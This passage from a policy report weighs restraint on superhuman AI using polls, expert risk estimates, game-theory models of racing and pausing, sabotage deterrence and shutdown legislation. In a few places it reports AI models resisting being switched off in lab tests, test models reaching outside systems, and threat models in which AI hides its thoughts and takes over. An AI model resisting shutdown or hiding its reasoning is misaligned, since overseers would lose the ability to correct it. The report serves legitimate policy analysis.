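| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
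|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths while they had AI. They seemed to keep part of that gain afterwards, but the remaining gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations, since three of the seven did very few in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that the doctors had neither gained nor lost skill. Among the experienced doctors, a fall as steep as the Polish one looks unlikely, though a smaller one is possible. They also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

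AI may even help beginners to learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) studied six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies on their own. Together, the studies don't settle whether AI erodes this skill. The experienced doctors in Poland and Norway could presumably relearn whatever they lost. Gradual disempowerment would involve a much slower loss of skill, which studies this short can't measure.

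### Keeping trials contained

Under the assumptions of the worked example, the best policy was a small trial, but a trial stays small only if its effects are contained. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached real outside systems during security tests, because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company's first search of its records missed one of the four, and that a later search of 481 million records found no others. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate.

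Berg and his colleagues could rely on sealed laboratories when they studied recombinant DNA in the 1970s. In this case, AI developers had a comparable barrier but lost it through an ordinary mistake, which they discovered only by reviewing old records. That delay is worrying for anyone who hopes to test a much more capable system safely, because people can't reverse something they haven't noticed. Separately, Palisade Research reported in 2025 that in laboratory tests, some models had interfered with attempts to switch them off.

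### Routine replacement and repair

However, companies routinely withdraw AI models, usually with little public attention. OpenAI retired six models from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that three versions of GPT-5.1 followed on 11 March, less than four months after their release. Only GPT-4o's retirement drew much public reaction. OpenAI also changes its models between releases, and says it adjusted the tone and relevance of GPT-5.3 Instant's answers in response to user feedback.

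People who favour building gradually can fairly point to this record. OpenAI's own checks missed a serious fault in the April 2025 update, and the company reversed the update after outsiders found the problem. That version did real damage to anyone it encouraged to self-harm, but the model itself was easy to withdraw. Supporters of restraint should accept that a private model today is about as reversible as any other online service.

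These reversals are easy because the models do nothing to prevent them and the company nearly always has something as good or better to offer instead. When OpenAI retires a model, it moves its customers to a newer one, and its April 2025 rollback only restored the version people had been using shortly before. No company or government has tried to take a whole level of AI ability away from everyone without replacing it. Governments would have to do that if they decided, after people had come to depend on superhuman AI, that building it had been a mistake.

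## Surveys and forecasts: what the public and experts think

Public and expert opinion matters to the argument for restraint in two ways. First, it is evidence about the risk. Nobody can measure the chance that superhuman AI would go wrong, but people who build or study AI may know something useful about it. Second, it bears on consent, because building superhuman AI would bind people who had no part in the decision. Experts' opinions deserve more weight on the risk, but experts have no more right than anyone else to accept a danger on everybody's behalf.

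### Ord's demand for consent

Ord told 80,000 Hours that nobody could get complete consensus for building superintelligence, but that it would be "kind of crazy" to build it against the will of almost everyone. He therefore sets his threshold at half the people on Earth.

Ord's threshold of half the world's people is hard to apply. About a quarter of them are under 15, and many adults have probably never thought about superintelligence, so a worldwide vote would mostly record first impressions. It's also unclear why half should be enough. If 51 patients accept a dangerous operation, they can't accept it on behalf of 49 others. Political majorities often impose risks on minorities, but the minority can usually hope to win a later vote and reverse the decision. An irreversible step removes that hope, which suggests that Ord should perhaps ask for more than half.

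Future people would probably outnumber everyone alive today, and nobody can ask them what they want. They might resent living under superintelligent machines, or resent ancestors who refused to build something that would have cured their diseases. Ord can reply that a moratorium lets them choose for themselves, which is a good answer as long as civilisation survives and later governments can lift the ban. But a worldwide moratorium would also bind people who never agreed to it, including some who would die waiting for it to end.

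No major technology has met Ord's standard. The United States built the atomic bomb in secret, and nobody asked the world about coal, antibiotics or the internet. Smaller groups have sometimes had a say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA experiments and appointed a panel of ordinary residents, who recommended allowing the work under stricter safety rules. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a finished nuclear power station, which never ran. Critics can fairly say that Ord demands something new. His best reply is that people could have given up most earlier technologies if they had come to regret them.

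### The poll behind the 2025 Statement

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns against dangerous AI, organised the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and released a poll with it. The poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI, including the claim that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They also read that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

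Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of these adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Campaigners usually quote the combined 64%. About 16% wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and the pollsters classed another 16% as ambiguous.

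Only 5% chose "as quickly as possible". In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, presented this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But that 95% includes about 11% who were content with normal business processes and everyone who was ambiguous or unsure, so the 64% figure is a fairer measure of opposition.

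Many people also supported conflicting policies. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI and 64% supported an immediate pause until someone proves it safe, so at least 37% supported both. More respondents supported regulating AI like software than supported the pause, and 39% of daily AI users supported "unrestricted development". Most respondents wanted caution, but their answers are weak evidence of which policy they would choose.

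Bryson Gillette found that 79% of people who scored high on a quiz about AI considered possible human extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so a high score partly reflects having heard about the dangers.

When asked who should decide about superhuman AI, respondents favoured international scientific organisations and national regulators. AI companies came fourth. Perhaps many people would accept a decision by institutions they trust, without wanting a vote of their own.

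### Other American polls and their wording

Independent pollsters have also found widespread worry. In the AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

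In 2023, by contrast, only about 49% of respondents to the AIMS survey, a poll of American attitudes to AI, thought development was too fast. Much of the apparent 15-point rise over the next three years may come from how the pollsters handled uncertainty. In the AIMS survey, 19% of respondents were uncertain, whereas almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave a definite answer. Among AIMS respondents with an opinion, about 60% already thought development was too fast. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* also describes another poll that asked about the speed of development in two ways. When the question gave more detail, support for speeding up rose from 8% to 15%, while support for slowing down stayed at 72%.

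Poll results differ even more on extinction. In March 2025, YouGov found that 37% of Americans were concerned that AI could end the human race. Eighteen months later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Fear has probably grown, but a "potential threat" is also easier to worry about than the end of the human race. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, says Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

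*68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, September 2026) reported strong support for a bill that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, September 2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Both can be true, because someone can want companies to keep improving ordinary AI and still oppose superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of American voters, when asked specifically about companies building superintelligent AI, were opposed.

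### Opinion in other countries

Americans make up about 4% of humanity, and people elsewhere often feel differently about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China and 80% in Indonesia thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos surveys people online, so its samples in poorer countries are more urban and educated than the general population. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that about half of adults in the United States, Australia and Brazil were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 16% in South Korea were.

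Neither survey asked about superintelligence, and people who like a translation app may still not want a machine that could overrule them. But supporters of restraint can't assume that the rest of the world agrees with Americans. If most people in China, India and Indonesia wanted superhuman AI, Ord's objection about consent would be much weaker, though his objection about danger would remain.

### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

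In autumn 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those they invited. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. But when Grace's team asked other researchers about the same outcome resulting from a failure to control AI, the median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the experts' answers depend heavily on the wording.

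The dates shifted even more with the question. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116.

Forecasters with good records are usually less worried than specialists. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median "superforecaster", someone who has done unusually well at predicting world events, gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median specialist gave 3%. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. This is a reason not to treat the superforecasters' lower extinction figure as the more reliable one, though it doesn't show that either group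 was wrong about extinction.

People who work on preventing such catastrophes are much more worried. In February 2026, 59 people attending a conference on the subject gave a median chance of 25% for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. They may know more about the danger than most AI researchers, but people who found it negligible would be unlikely to choose that work. AI researchers have an incentive to play down the danger, since many would lose money or status if governments restricted their field.

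### Individual estimates and the reasons behind them

Irving's estimate of about 50% is a rough one. He means that the most basic disagreements about AI safety remain open, and he doesn't expect anyone to resolve them until it is too late to change course. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), he thinks an AI system would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning with other AI systems. AI companies already train for very similar abilities.

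Irving is pessimistic about resolving the disagreements, which makes his call for a pause harder to defend. If no research could settle them before somebody builds superhuman AI, people would learn little from a pause. His case is stronger if he means only that companies are moving too fast for research to keep up.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He thinks the risk of an AI takeover in that year is nearer 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers go at full speed without precautions that would slow them significantly. Together, the full-speed figures imply that superintelligence built that quickly would have more than a 30% chance of taking over. He also fears that a company that tried to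 delay would have its systems or methods stolen, which is one reason he wants companies to halt algorithmic progress until their security improves.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo puts the probability above 50% and Erdil puts it around 20%, though Erdil says 10–20% in the conversation. They differ mainly over whether AI systems could keep finding better methods on a roughly fixed supply of chips and data, with each improvement speeding up the next. Erdil sees too little evidence that this would continue for long. Kokotajlo expects companies to fully automate AI research and thinks this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He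 thinks weaknesses such as needing too much data would then disappear fairly quickly.

Erdil also thinks it is too early to pause, although he accepts that civilisation needs a plan. He and Kokotajlo therefore disagree partly about when a pause would do the most good, which a better estimate of the odds would not settle.

| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
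| Specialists, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| Irving, 2026 | Everyone dies because of AI | No date | About 50% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | Within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Erdil, 2026 | Intelligence explosion | Before 2029 | 10–20% |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Intelligence explosion | Before 2029 | Over 50% |

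Averaging these figures would be a mistake, because they describe different events over different periods. An intelligence explosion might also turn out well. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists an even wider range, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% chance of doom to Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance at 10–20%, says anyone giving such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

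### Why the numbers differ so much

Differences in values don't seem to be the main reason people give different numbers. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI models to extract the reasoning behind 209 conclusions about existential risk from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. The speakers disagreed mostly about cause and effect and about what would happen, rather than about values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the present state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Irreversibility is one of the main points in dispute between them, though podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts.

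Discussion alone has not resolved disagreements like these, though evidence could in principle. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for a long structured debate, and at the end the worried group still gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12%. The groups were much closer on whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, with the worried group giving 40% and the sceptics 30%. Many of the sceptics seem to expect serious trouble eventually, which would leave more time to prepare.

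Even rough estimates of the risk can affect the decision to build or wait. In the worked example with invented payoffs, waiting was justified, assuming perfect learning, once the chance of a bad outcome exceeded about 2.4%. The researchers' 5% is above that threshold and the superforecasters' 0.38% is below it. If extinction counts as a far greater loss than in that example, even 0.38% could be too high to justify building at once. The surveys show that many informed people think the risk is large enough to matter, but they can't establish its size because nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction.

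Gowers, a leading mathematician, has joined an AI safety institute's advisory panel because he doesn't know how worried to be, which is a reasonable position for an outsider. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he notes that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. This calculation, like Ord's, supports more research but not necessarily a halt.

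### When nobody knows the date

Ord's own forecast is unusually broad. He predicts when AI will be capable of taking over the world and will at least double the speed of scientific progress. His median is 2038, but his 80% range runs from about three years to more than a century. He can't rule out that it will happen within nine months.

He objects to politicians who treat such uncertainty as permission to assume whichever date suits them. Suppose experts disagree about whether a volcano near a town will erupt within a year or only after ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should also start on lava barriers, which will take years to build. Governments likewise need emergency measures in case AI arrives soon, as well as treaties and research that may take a decade.

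The wide range of forecast dates for superhuman AI also makes it hard to know how much a moratorium would restrict companies. A ban that applies only to systems far more capable than today's would restrict them very little for many years if superhuman AI is decades away. If it is one or two years away, the same ban would soon stop some of the world's richest companies from doing what their investors are paying for.

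## Game theory: whether rivalry defeats restraint

The most common objection to restraint is that companies and governments can't be sure their rivals will also give up superhuman AI. They would find it much easier to give it up themselves if they could be. But if one country or company holds back, the argument goes, a less careful one will take the irreversible step instead, and everyone will face the same danger anyway.

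The worked example in the decision theory discussion treated the chance that a rival builds first as fixed. But a real rival chooses whether to build, partly by guessing what everyone else will do.

### The payoffs

Suppose two equally matched states must each choose whether to race towards superhuman AI or hold back. A state that races alone gains 10, and the state it leaves behind loses 10. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so these gains and losses cancel out on average. Each state loses 100 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if one state races and 7.5% if both do. These numbers are invented. The table gives the average payoffs.

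| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −15, B: 5 |
| **A races** | A: 5, B: −15 | A: −7.5, B: −7.5 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. A gets 5 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −7.5 instead of −15 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race, although both would have been better off if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

The result changes as the states' estimate of the danger rises. In the next table, the chance of catastrophe is still 1.5 times as high when both race, and each state's payoff is still 0 if both hold back.

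| Chance of catastrophe if one state races | Racing alone | Being left behind | Both racing | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | −15 | −7.5 | Both race |
| 15% | −5 | −25 | −22.5 | Both race, or both hold back |
| 25% | −15 | −35 | −37.5 | Both hold back |

An outcome is an equilibrium if neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. Below a 10% chance of catastrophe, both states race. Above 20%, each holds back even if the other doesn't. Between 10% and 20%, each wants to do whatever the other does, so the result depends on whether they trust each other to hold back. This middle case is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, the thresholds would fall to 1% and 2%.

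Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, thinks people too readily assume that AI rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, a country believes that its own superintelligence would have a 50% chance of causing extinction and its rival's a 60% chance, but that the eventual risk would be only 10% if neither rushed. The country has a strong reason to rush if its rival does, but if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%. Suppose the country values a shared world order halfway between leading and living under its rival. Rushing when the rival holds back would then make sense only if the country thought extinction barely worse than living under that rival.

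Restraint requires both sides to think the danger is high enough, however. If A puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% and B puts it at 5%, B will race whatever A does, and A's best response is to race as well. One optimistic government can therefore start a race that the other does not want. Carlsmith acknowledges that such a government might not even want an agreement for everyone to slow down.

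### When a pause serves each state's interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out these conditions more generally. It responds to critics such as the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that said a halt by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence.

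Their model also has two states. A state that wins safely gets 1, and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states C. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing one, and a state that pauses has none but is less likely to win. Let P be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. It will pause alongside a pausing rival if

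C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1,

and it will pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

Here B measures how much racing improves a state's chances. It equals 0.15/σ, where σ stands for uncertainty about the technology.

For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race with σ at 0.1, the two thresholds for C are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, racing is the only stable outcome. Between the thresholds the states are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 both pause. A government at the lower threshold would accept up to a 39% chance of catastrophe to turn certain defeat into victory, while one at the upper threshold would accept only about 10%. Cold War leaders sometimes risked nuclear war rather than give way, so it isn't obvious that every government would refuse such a gamble.

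A state with a clear lead, one that would win 88% of the time on equal terms, pauses once C exceeds about 1.4, even if its rival keeps racing. The weaker state races until C reaches about 3.6, because the leader's caution gives it a chance to overtake. Above that, both pause without needing to trust each other. Making defeat less harmful also favors restraint. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds for equal rivals drop to about 0.8 and 5.9.

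The paper's subtitle refers to a "moratorium", but when both states pause in the model, one of them still wins and collects the prize, only without any danger. The model therefore compares careful building with hasty building, and is little help in judging whether states would agree that nobody should build at all. Roussel and colleagues also list several simplifications: the states choose only once, they see the same danger, and the race ends when one of them succeeds. The researchers expect that adding more countries would make pausing harder.

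Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates, but they argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite polls, the open letter of 2023, the summit of 28 countries at Bletchley Park that year, the safety institutes that followed, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. This is fairly weak evidence about what governments would give up, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

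### The case for staying ahead

Some people conclude that the more careful side should make sure it builds superhuman AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues for this in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to automate research and then factories, so that the leading economies might grow by tens of percent a year. They could build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones, and within years any military without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed. If somebody is going to have that much power, he wants it to be the democracies. He also argues that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to work on safety at the most dangerous moment, which it would hardly have with China a few weeks behind.

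Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a similar strategy in 2024. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, gain a clear military advantage, and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it.

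The model gives this view some support, since a state with a clear lead can safely pause when one level with its rival can't. But Carlsmith points out that a state can slow down in this way, which he calls "burning a lead", only for as long as its lead lasts. If everyone races to gain a lead, nobody may have much of one to burn. The strategy also depends on each government judging its own carefulness correctly. In Carlsmith's example, a country has a reason to rush because it thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Two rivals can both believe this, though at least one must be wrong.

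### Inviting a pre-emptive strike

Ord objects that a race for dominance ignores what the other side would do. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he asks people to look at Aschenbrenner's plan from China's position. If American AI could soon disarm China or overthrow its government, China's nuclear weapons would lose all their value the day someone switched that AI on. China would therefore have a strong incentive to threaten nuclear war while the threat still worked. Ord compares the plan to moving a chess queen to a square where the opponent can take it and hoping they don't notice. He has heard that there are five Chinese translations of Aschenbrenner's essay, which suggests that people in China already know about the plan.

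He sees a precedent in the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. A working shield would have made the Soviet arsenal useless, so even this defensive-sounding plan gave Moscow a reason to strike first.

The Soviet Union didn't strike, however, and the shield never worked. A government that fears a rival's technology may always find it less frightening to wait another year, build its own version or hope that the rival fails. Starting a nuclear war would also be close to suicidal. Ord's argument gives stronger reason to believe that pursuing dominance would be dangerous than that China would attack. Fear could still cause trouble before anyone has such a system. Papers collected in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether that ambiguous period might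 be more dangerous than the race itself.

Ord thinks the same fear could lead to an agreement. People who have negotiated with China are often jaded, but he says none of them has negotiated over anything a hundredth as important. He also expects the danger to become obvious, as it did with COVID-19. He followed its spread closely in early 2020 and cancelled an American book tour about two weeks before everyone could see why. If AI improves gradually, leaders may similarly come to see the threat without relying on anyone's extrapolation. This would help only if they see it while an agreement is still possible.

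### How a leader could reassure its rivals

A leading state could try to remove the reason for a strike. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't engage in "trampling", their term for using powerful AI to threaten rivals' survival. They call this promise "restraint", so a state could show restraint in their sense and still build the system.

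A government's promise not to trample its rivals is hard to trust, because a government that meant to trample them would make the same promise. One remedy is to attach a penalty to breaking the promise, for example by making it publicly so that voters and allies can punish a leader who breaks it. Powerful AI makes this harder in two ways. A penalty that looks severe today may look trivial to a government that is about to dominate the world. The government's intentions may also change, because new leaders take office or because power corrupts the existing ones.

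A stronger remedy, which Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee", is to make trampling difficult or impossible. They discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for how AI models behave, using hardware to prevent models from having certain abilities, and changing who can authorise the use of models in war. Some of their other ideas depend on technology that does not exist yet.

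They accept that full reassurance would be very hard if rivals were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to exploit it. But rivals are unlikely to be certain. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that AI could provide such an advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that it would then trample China. The overall chance of China being trampled is 10%. A pledge that lowered the 40% to 20% would cut the overall chance to 5%, which might be enough to prevent a war. The reassurance might also need to last only until China caught up.

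In the earlier model, reassurance lowers W, the harm from losing, which makes a mutual pause easier to reach. But it doesn't reduce the risk of losing control of the AI. Even a rival fully convinced of American goodwill would share the catastrophe if the Americans lost control of their AI.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on threats instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that if one state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals can sabotage the project. The rivals might start with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and could end by bombing data centres. A state that expects this has much less reason to try. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the position of the leading powers, because AI projects are relatively easy to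 sabotage.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject both a voluntary moratorium and a secret crash programme. They expect a moratorium to fail because armed forces want some of the dangerous abilities it would be meant to prevent, such as hacking, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They expect rivals to notice a crash programme and attack it. To keep this threat of attack stable, they want governments to make clear what they would attack and how they would escalate, and to build data centres away from cities so that a strike would kill few people.

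A bid for dominance through AI, unlike a nuclear attack, may look like ordinary research until late. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sets out arguments on both sides. If AI took months or years to become decisive, China would probably notice in time, though an unexpected algorithmic breakthrough might surprise it. If progress was slower still, the United States might never gain a decisive advantage. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, presumes that sufficiently strong AI could upend nuclear deterrence. IAPS gives reasons to doubt this, since even an early superintelligence might struggle to neutralise a rival's weapons before the rival noticed and intervened.

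Carlsmith thinks the arrangement looks dangerously unstable, partly because it would fail if states learned to defend their projects. But he sees a serious advantage in that it could grow out of existing rivalries without negotiation. It would do little about irreversibility, however. Bombing a data centre destroys chips, but the researchers' ideas survive and any stolen copies of the model still work. And if two states advanced side by side, each satisfied that the other wasn't pulling ahead, one might lose control of its AI before either attacked.

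### What could break a halt

Even a leader willing to hold back may be unable to if somebody can steal its work. In *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo discusses with 80,000 Hours, China steals a powerful model from an American company, which makes the race worse. If a company stopped to study a dangerous model, the weights would still be on its servers, and a thief could take them and continue developing the model. According to the 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, most AI companies were then at the second or third of five security levels. Protection against the most capable states required the fifth, which might take five years of research and a lot of money to reach.

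Better security can also encourage racing. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* points out that a winner whose model can easily be stolen won't stay ahead for long, so securing the weights makes winning more valuable. Governments would probably still want the security, because without it any competent spy agency could end a halt. But it would be most useful if they had an agreement in place before the added value of winning tempted them to race.

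Wiblin warned that chips could also pile up during a halt. If the world's stock doubled every year for four years, developers would resume with 16 times as much computing power. Ord replied that governments could limit chip production by restricting the handful of companies that make crucial chipmaking equipment. A long moratorium might also discourage investors from paying for chips that nobody was allowed to use.

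Algorithmic progress is harder to stop. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would do so in about four and a half. The estimate has an uncertainty range of five to 14 months, so the developer with a tenth could take anywhere from about 17 months to almost four years. A halt would probably slow algorithmic research by leaving fewer people and chips to do it, but AI systems that do research themselves could speed it up.

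Wiblin also worries that a halt would leave developers close together just below the limit. This is more serious than it sounds if Roussel and colleagues are right about leads. In their model of two states, both pause once C exceeds about 3.6 if one has a clear lead. If the weaker state catches up during the halt, neither can count on the other to pause until C reaches 8.9. A halt could therefore create a close race, which would make stopping again much harder.

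This argument counts more against halts with a fixed end date than against restraint in general. A moratorium sets no date for restarting, so nobody can prepare for one, and Ord thinks that holding back could come to seem normal over time. Carlsmith similarly objects to imagining one long pause followed by a return to the old race. He would keep restraint in place at each new level of ability, with developers showing that the next step was safe before they took it.

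### When restraint helps and when it backfires

Carlsmith thinks rivalry between companies in the same country is easier to manage than rivalry between states, because a government can impose the same rules on every company. He is still fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation. He would like companies to make their case for safety in at least as much detail as the nuclear power and airline industries must. He would also make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that the system met clear standards.

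His most original point is that rival states would find it hard to resume development after a halt. Within one country, a neutral regulator can read a company's secret safety case and approve the next model. An international regulator would need staff from rival countries, or at least staff every government trusted not to leak. If the United States showed such a body its best methods, it would have to assume that China would soon have them and that secret projects elsewhere might get them too. The leading country would therefore have to give away much of its lead to move forward safely. A treaty that only imposes a halt avoids this problem but provides no way to lift the halt.

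Carlsmith is most worried that restraint could concentrate power. A worldwide limit might lead governments to merge AI development into one project, or to let one country enforce the rules through overwhelming military strength. Democracies could also lose their lead to authoritarian states that kept building, and a badly run halt could produce a backlash without making anyone safer. He thinks some supporters of restraint have been too unwilling to admit these trade-offs. But unrestrained development could also concentrate power, and a halt would give people more time to prepare for that.

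On balance, he favours serious efforts to make restraint possible. He thinks a large coalition that controlled computing power could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, which he considers the most valuable years for safety research. He doubts that a halt could last for decades, mainly because inspectors can't observe improvements in algorithms. He also warns that countries may race simply because each assumes the other will. In a stag hunt, a government that says its rival is bound to cheat gives that rival a good reason to cheat.

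## Policies that would follow from the argument

A policy based on irreversibility should keep open the choices that building superhuman AI would close, and close as few others as possible. The table lists six proposals, starting with the one that closes off the least.

| Policy | What it forbids | What ends it | How others check | What it mainly guards against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep development reversible | Running systems nobody can shut down, publishing dangerous weights | Nothing, since the rules are permanent | Shutdown drills, audits | Uncontrolled copies |
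| Slow it down | Runaway automated research, secret projects | Solving alignment, perhaps by 2040 | Devices in data centres, published research | Loss of control, concentrated power |
| Halt one line of work | New training methods | Better security, and perhaps alignment | Auditors, interviews with researchers | Theft that makes stopping impossible |
| Moratorium | Superhuman AI | A decision to lift it | Depends on where the line is | Loss of control, lack of consent |
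| Treaty ban | Large training runs, some research, unmonitored chips | Agreement between the governing states | Inspectors, chip tracking, spying | Extinction, loss of control |
| Build tools instead | AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous | A deliberate choice by humanity | Computing caps, licences | Loss of control, dependence |

### Keeping development reversible

The mildest policy would let companies keep building as long as somebody can still undo what they have built. In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill to require kill switch*, 2026). It would also let the government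 order a shutdown (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

A rule that developers must be able to switch off their AI systems would be easy to follow today, since companies withdraw models all the time. It would be more useful if regulators held drills in which a company switched a system off and its customers had to manage without it. A drill would show whether a hospital or a bank had come to depend on the system, which a written shutdown plan might not. The policy also needs limits on releasing models for others to run, because developers can't switch off copies on other people's computers.

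These measures would probably fail against a system that could anticipate a shutdown. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must therefore act before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once someone has trained one, governments would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which takes much more intrusive monitoring.

### Slowing down until about 2040

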